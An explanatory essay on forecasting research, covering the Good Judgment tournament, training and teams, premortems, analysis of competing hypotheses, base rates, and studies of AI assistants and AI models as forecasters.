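Good methods could still produce terrible scores on a single question. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the base rate, and sensibly lowered their forecasts as quiet weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman caught working illegally in South Korean waters fatally stabbed a coast guard officer. The officer's death counted, and trained teams scored 1.44, about what a steady forecast of 15% would have scored. This was worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

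Some press reports said that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence officers with access to classified information. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence in 2022 and found this misleading. The figure compared the project's best formula for combining forecasts with a prediction market in which analysts traded, so part of the gap came from the formula. When the project's volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, which is still impressive because the analysts could read classified reports.

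### What the hour of training taught

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training through all four years. The training never took more than an hour. It taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates, use statistical models where they existed, revise forecasts when news arrived, and watch for common biases such as overconfidence. Later versions added advice on politics, such as working out who holds power and what they want.

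Trained people who worked alone had Brier scores 6% to 12% lower than untrained people, depending on the year. The gain was modest, but large for an hour of training, and it lasted for months. Earlier attempts to cure biases by just telling people about them had mostly done little. Experience in a previous year's tournament, by contrast, made no significant difference to accuracy.

Training may have worked partly by making people pay more attention. In the third year, trained forecasters made 4.3 forecasts per question and untrained ones made 1.9. Chang and colleagues found evidence in the data from some years that this extra effort accounted for part of the gain.

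Other organisations have taken up the idea. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a calibration game that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned to train its staff.

### Less noise or less bias?

Satopää and colleagues analysed this tournament with their model of bias, information and noise. They found that the training, which its designers meant to reduce biases, had little effect on bias as they defined it in the model.

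They first arranged the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. Like Tetlock's political experts, untrained volunteers working alone gave change too high a probability on average. Their estimated bias was 0.46 on the model's scale. Someone with that bias, no noise and no information about particular events would give every change a 33% chance instead of 19%. Training lowered the bias to 0.45, which still gives 33%.

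To find out how much each improvement mattered, Satopää and colleagues calculated how the Brier score would change as they altered the three quantities one at a time. Because the quantities interact, the results depend on the order of the changes, so they averaged the results over all six possible orders. The table shows how much each change lowered the score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score, for forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known.

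| | Through less bias | Through more information | Through less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who worked alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecaster teams instead of ordinary trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

By these estimates, superforecasters had more information than other people, but being consistent did more to improve their accuracy.

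However, the finding depends on the model's definition of bias, which covers only forecasts that are too high or too low on average. The model treats overconfidence as noise, because random scatter pushes forecasts towards 0% and 100%. Most psychologists would call overconfidence a bias. Mellers and colleagues found that training made people less overconfident, which is compatible with the model's result. The training did little to reduce people's tendency to expect change.

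The distinction matters for combining forecasts. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. If a hundred forecasters all err in the same direction, their average will too.

About ten days before a question closed, the superforecasters also began to give probabilities of change that were too low. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were taking a risk to top the leaderboard. Suppose a superforecaster thinks an event has a 5% chance. Saying so gives her the best expected Brier score, 0.0475 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Saying 0.5% worsens it slightly, to 0.0495, but 19 times in 20 the event won't happen, and she will finish just ahead of a rival who honestly said 5%.

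### Premortems

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 article. Before a project begins, its leader asks the team to imagine that the project has failed completely. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until all have been shared, and the leader uses the list to improve the plan. The exercise gives people who would normally keep quiet about their doubts a reason to voice them.

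Klein cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington on "prospective hindsight", which means imagining that a future event has already happened. The researchers compared the number and kind of reasons that people gave for imaginary events, which had no correct explanations, so Klein overstated the result when he said that prospective hindsight made people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Treating the outcome as certain also seemed to matter more than imagining looking back on it.

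In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem by asking 178 people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic at a university. People who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than people who criticised it in other ways, such as listing its pros and cons. But nobody carried out the plan, so we can't tell whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

Most plans are too optimistic, so lower confidence will often be an improvement. But using a premortem to estimate the odds of a disaster would be a mistake. Tetlock's experts overestimated the odds of events after imagining in detail how they might happen, and a team that has just spent an hour imagining failure could do the same.

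### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, developed a method to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An analyst using it lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece is consistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them doesn't help her choose between them, so she sets it aside. She favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

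Intelligence agencies taught this method for years with little evidence that it worked. In a small 2008 experiment, Paul Lehner and his colleagues found that it reduced confirmation bias only among people with no background in intelligence. In 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who had not. The trained analysts were slightly less accurate, and their probabilities were less likely to add up properly.

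After the analysts had finished, the researchers adjusted each person's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across people. This did help, reducing the typical error by 61%.

One weakness of the method is that a simple count ignores how strong each piece of evidence is. Suppose investigators are deciding whether a fire was an accident or arson. Three clues are each 1.5 times as likely if it was arson, and one is 20 times as likely if it was an accident. The count favours arson by three to one. But if the clues are independent, they should shift the odds towards an accident by a factor of 20/1.5³, or about 6. Heuer did tell analysts to give more weight to the most telling evidence, but this is easy to forget when looking at a table full of ticks and crosses.

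### Considering the opposite

A simpler remedy is to ask why an answer might be wrong before settling on it. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one with results on each side. People usually find fault with studies whose results they dislike. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased made no difference. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them to ask whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

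Considering reasons against an answer also reduces overconfidence. In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people write down reasons for or against their answers to general-knowledge questions. Writing reasons against an answer made people's confidence more realistic. Writing reasons for it did not, apparently because people can think of those without help.

Trying to think of too many alternatives can backfire. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker told people how the war between the British and the Gurkhas had ended, then asked them to think of other ways it could have gone. Those asked for ten alternatives showed more hindsight bias, apparently because they found the task so hard that they decided no other outcome had been likely. A forecaster is probably better off looking for two or three good objections.

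### Starting from base rates

A forecaster can start from a base rate, then adjust for the details of the case. Chang and colleagues apply this to Iraq in 2003. About 4% of countries had nuclear weapons, and 13% had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as did 17% of countries in the Middle East. To raise the probability from 17% to 95%, an analyst would need evidence 95 times as likely if Iraq had such weapons as if it didn't.

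Considering the base rate would have led analysts to question whether their evidence was as strong as they thought, and Chang and colleagues found no record that they did so. The base rate would not have given them the right answer, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and was not a typical country.

In the tournament's fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes for the principles they had used. Forecasts based on comparable cases scored 0.17 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with no box ticked (lower is better). Some of this gap probably arises because events with an obvious base rate are easier to forecast. Such comparisons can be very misleading. Forecasts where people said they had reviewed their past mistakes had the worst score, 1.04, most likely because people review their mistakes after a bad forecast.

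### AI assistants and AI forecasters

AI assistants can also improve people's forecasts. Philipp Schoenegger and his colleagues (2025) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult. One version of the assistant was designed to follow the superforecasters' advice, and another to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A comparison group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts. People with either of the first two assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the comparison group.

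Surprisingly, the badly designed assistant helped about as much as the good one. When the researchers excluded one unusual question, the good assistant helped more, with a gain of 41% against 29%. But much of the benefit may have come from discussing the question with a capable model, whatever advice it gave. Six questions are also too few to show how the assistants would perform in general.

AI systems also forecast on their own, and the Forecasting Research Institute tests them continually on ForecastBench. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI model had 0.101, on the scale from 0 to 1. By extending the trend in a straight line, the institute projected that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The superforecasters had answered their questions in 2024, so the comparison relies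 on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of each set of questions.

AI's forecasts of science look much worse. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models, the newest of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on advances published after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.4 correctly chose which of four approaches would lead to an advance 79% of the time, but it was right only 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen by a given date. No model scored above 53% on the date questions, where always answering "no" would have scored 57%. The models were also overconfident.

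All six models predicted that advances would come later than they did, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4. It predicted one finding about opioid drugs for November 2029, but the finding appeared in December 2025. The way the researchers chose the events would make even a good forecaster look slow, so these errors may not show that the models underestimate scientific progress. Suppose many advances are each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and a forecaster sensibly guesses five years for each. If researchers check after two years, they can include only the advances that have already arrived, which took one year on average. Her guesses for those advances will be four years too late on average. The yes-or-no questions don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that the models forecast science badly.

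### Forecasts for decades ahead

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that resolve quickly. The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and Satopää and colleagues left out any that lasted more than 180. No experiment has tested whether the same training, teams or selection would improve forecasts for 2050.

Some of the benefits might carry over to longer-range forecasts, since people who contradict themselves less and avoid careless claims of certainty should do better over any period. But superforecasters earned their title on short-term questions with regular feedback, and in 2022 they underestimated how much AI would progress in just three years. Starting from base rates is also harder when nothing similar has happened before, because people can reasonably disagree about which cases to compare.

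Bias may also matter more in longer-range forecasts. In the tournament, teams gained more from reducing bias 60 days before a question closed than near the end. If that pattern continued for decades, averaging many forecasts would remove less of the error, but 60 days is very little to extrapolate from. To test this, researchers would have to train a random half of a large group, ask everyone about the 2040s, and wait for the outcomes.
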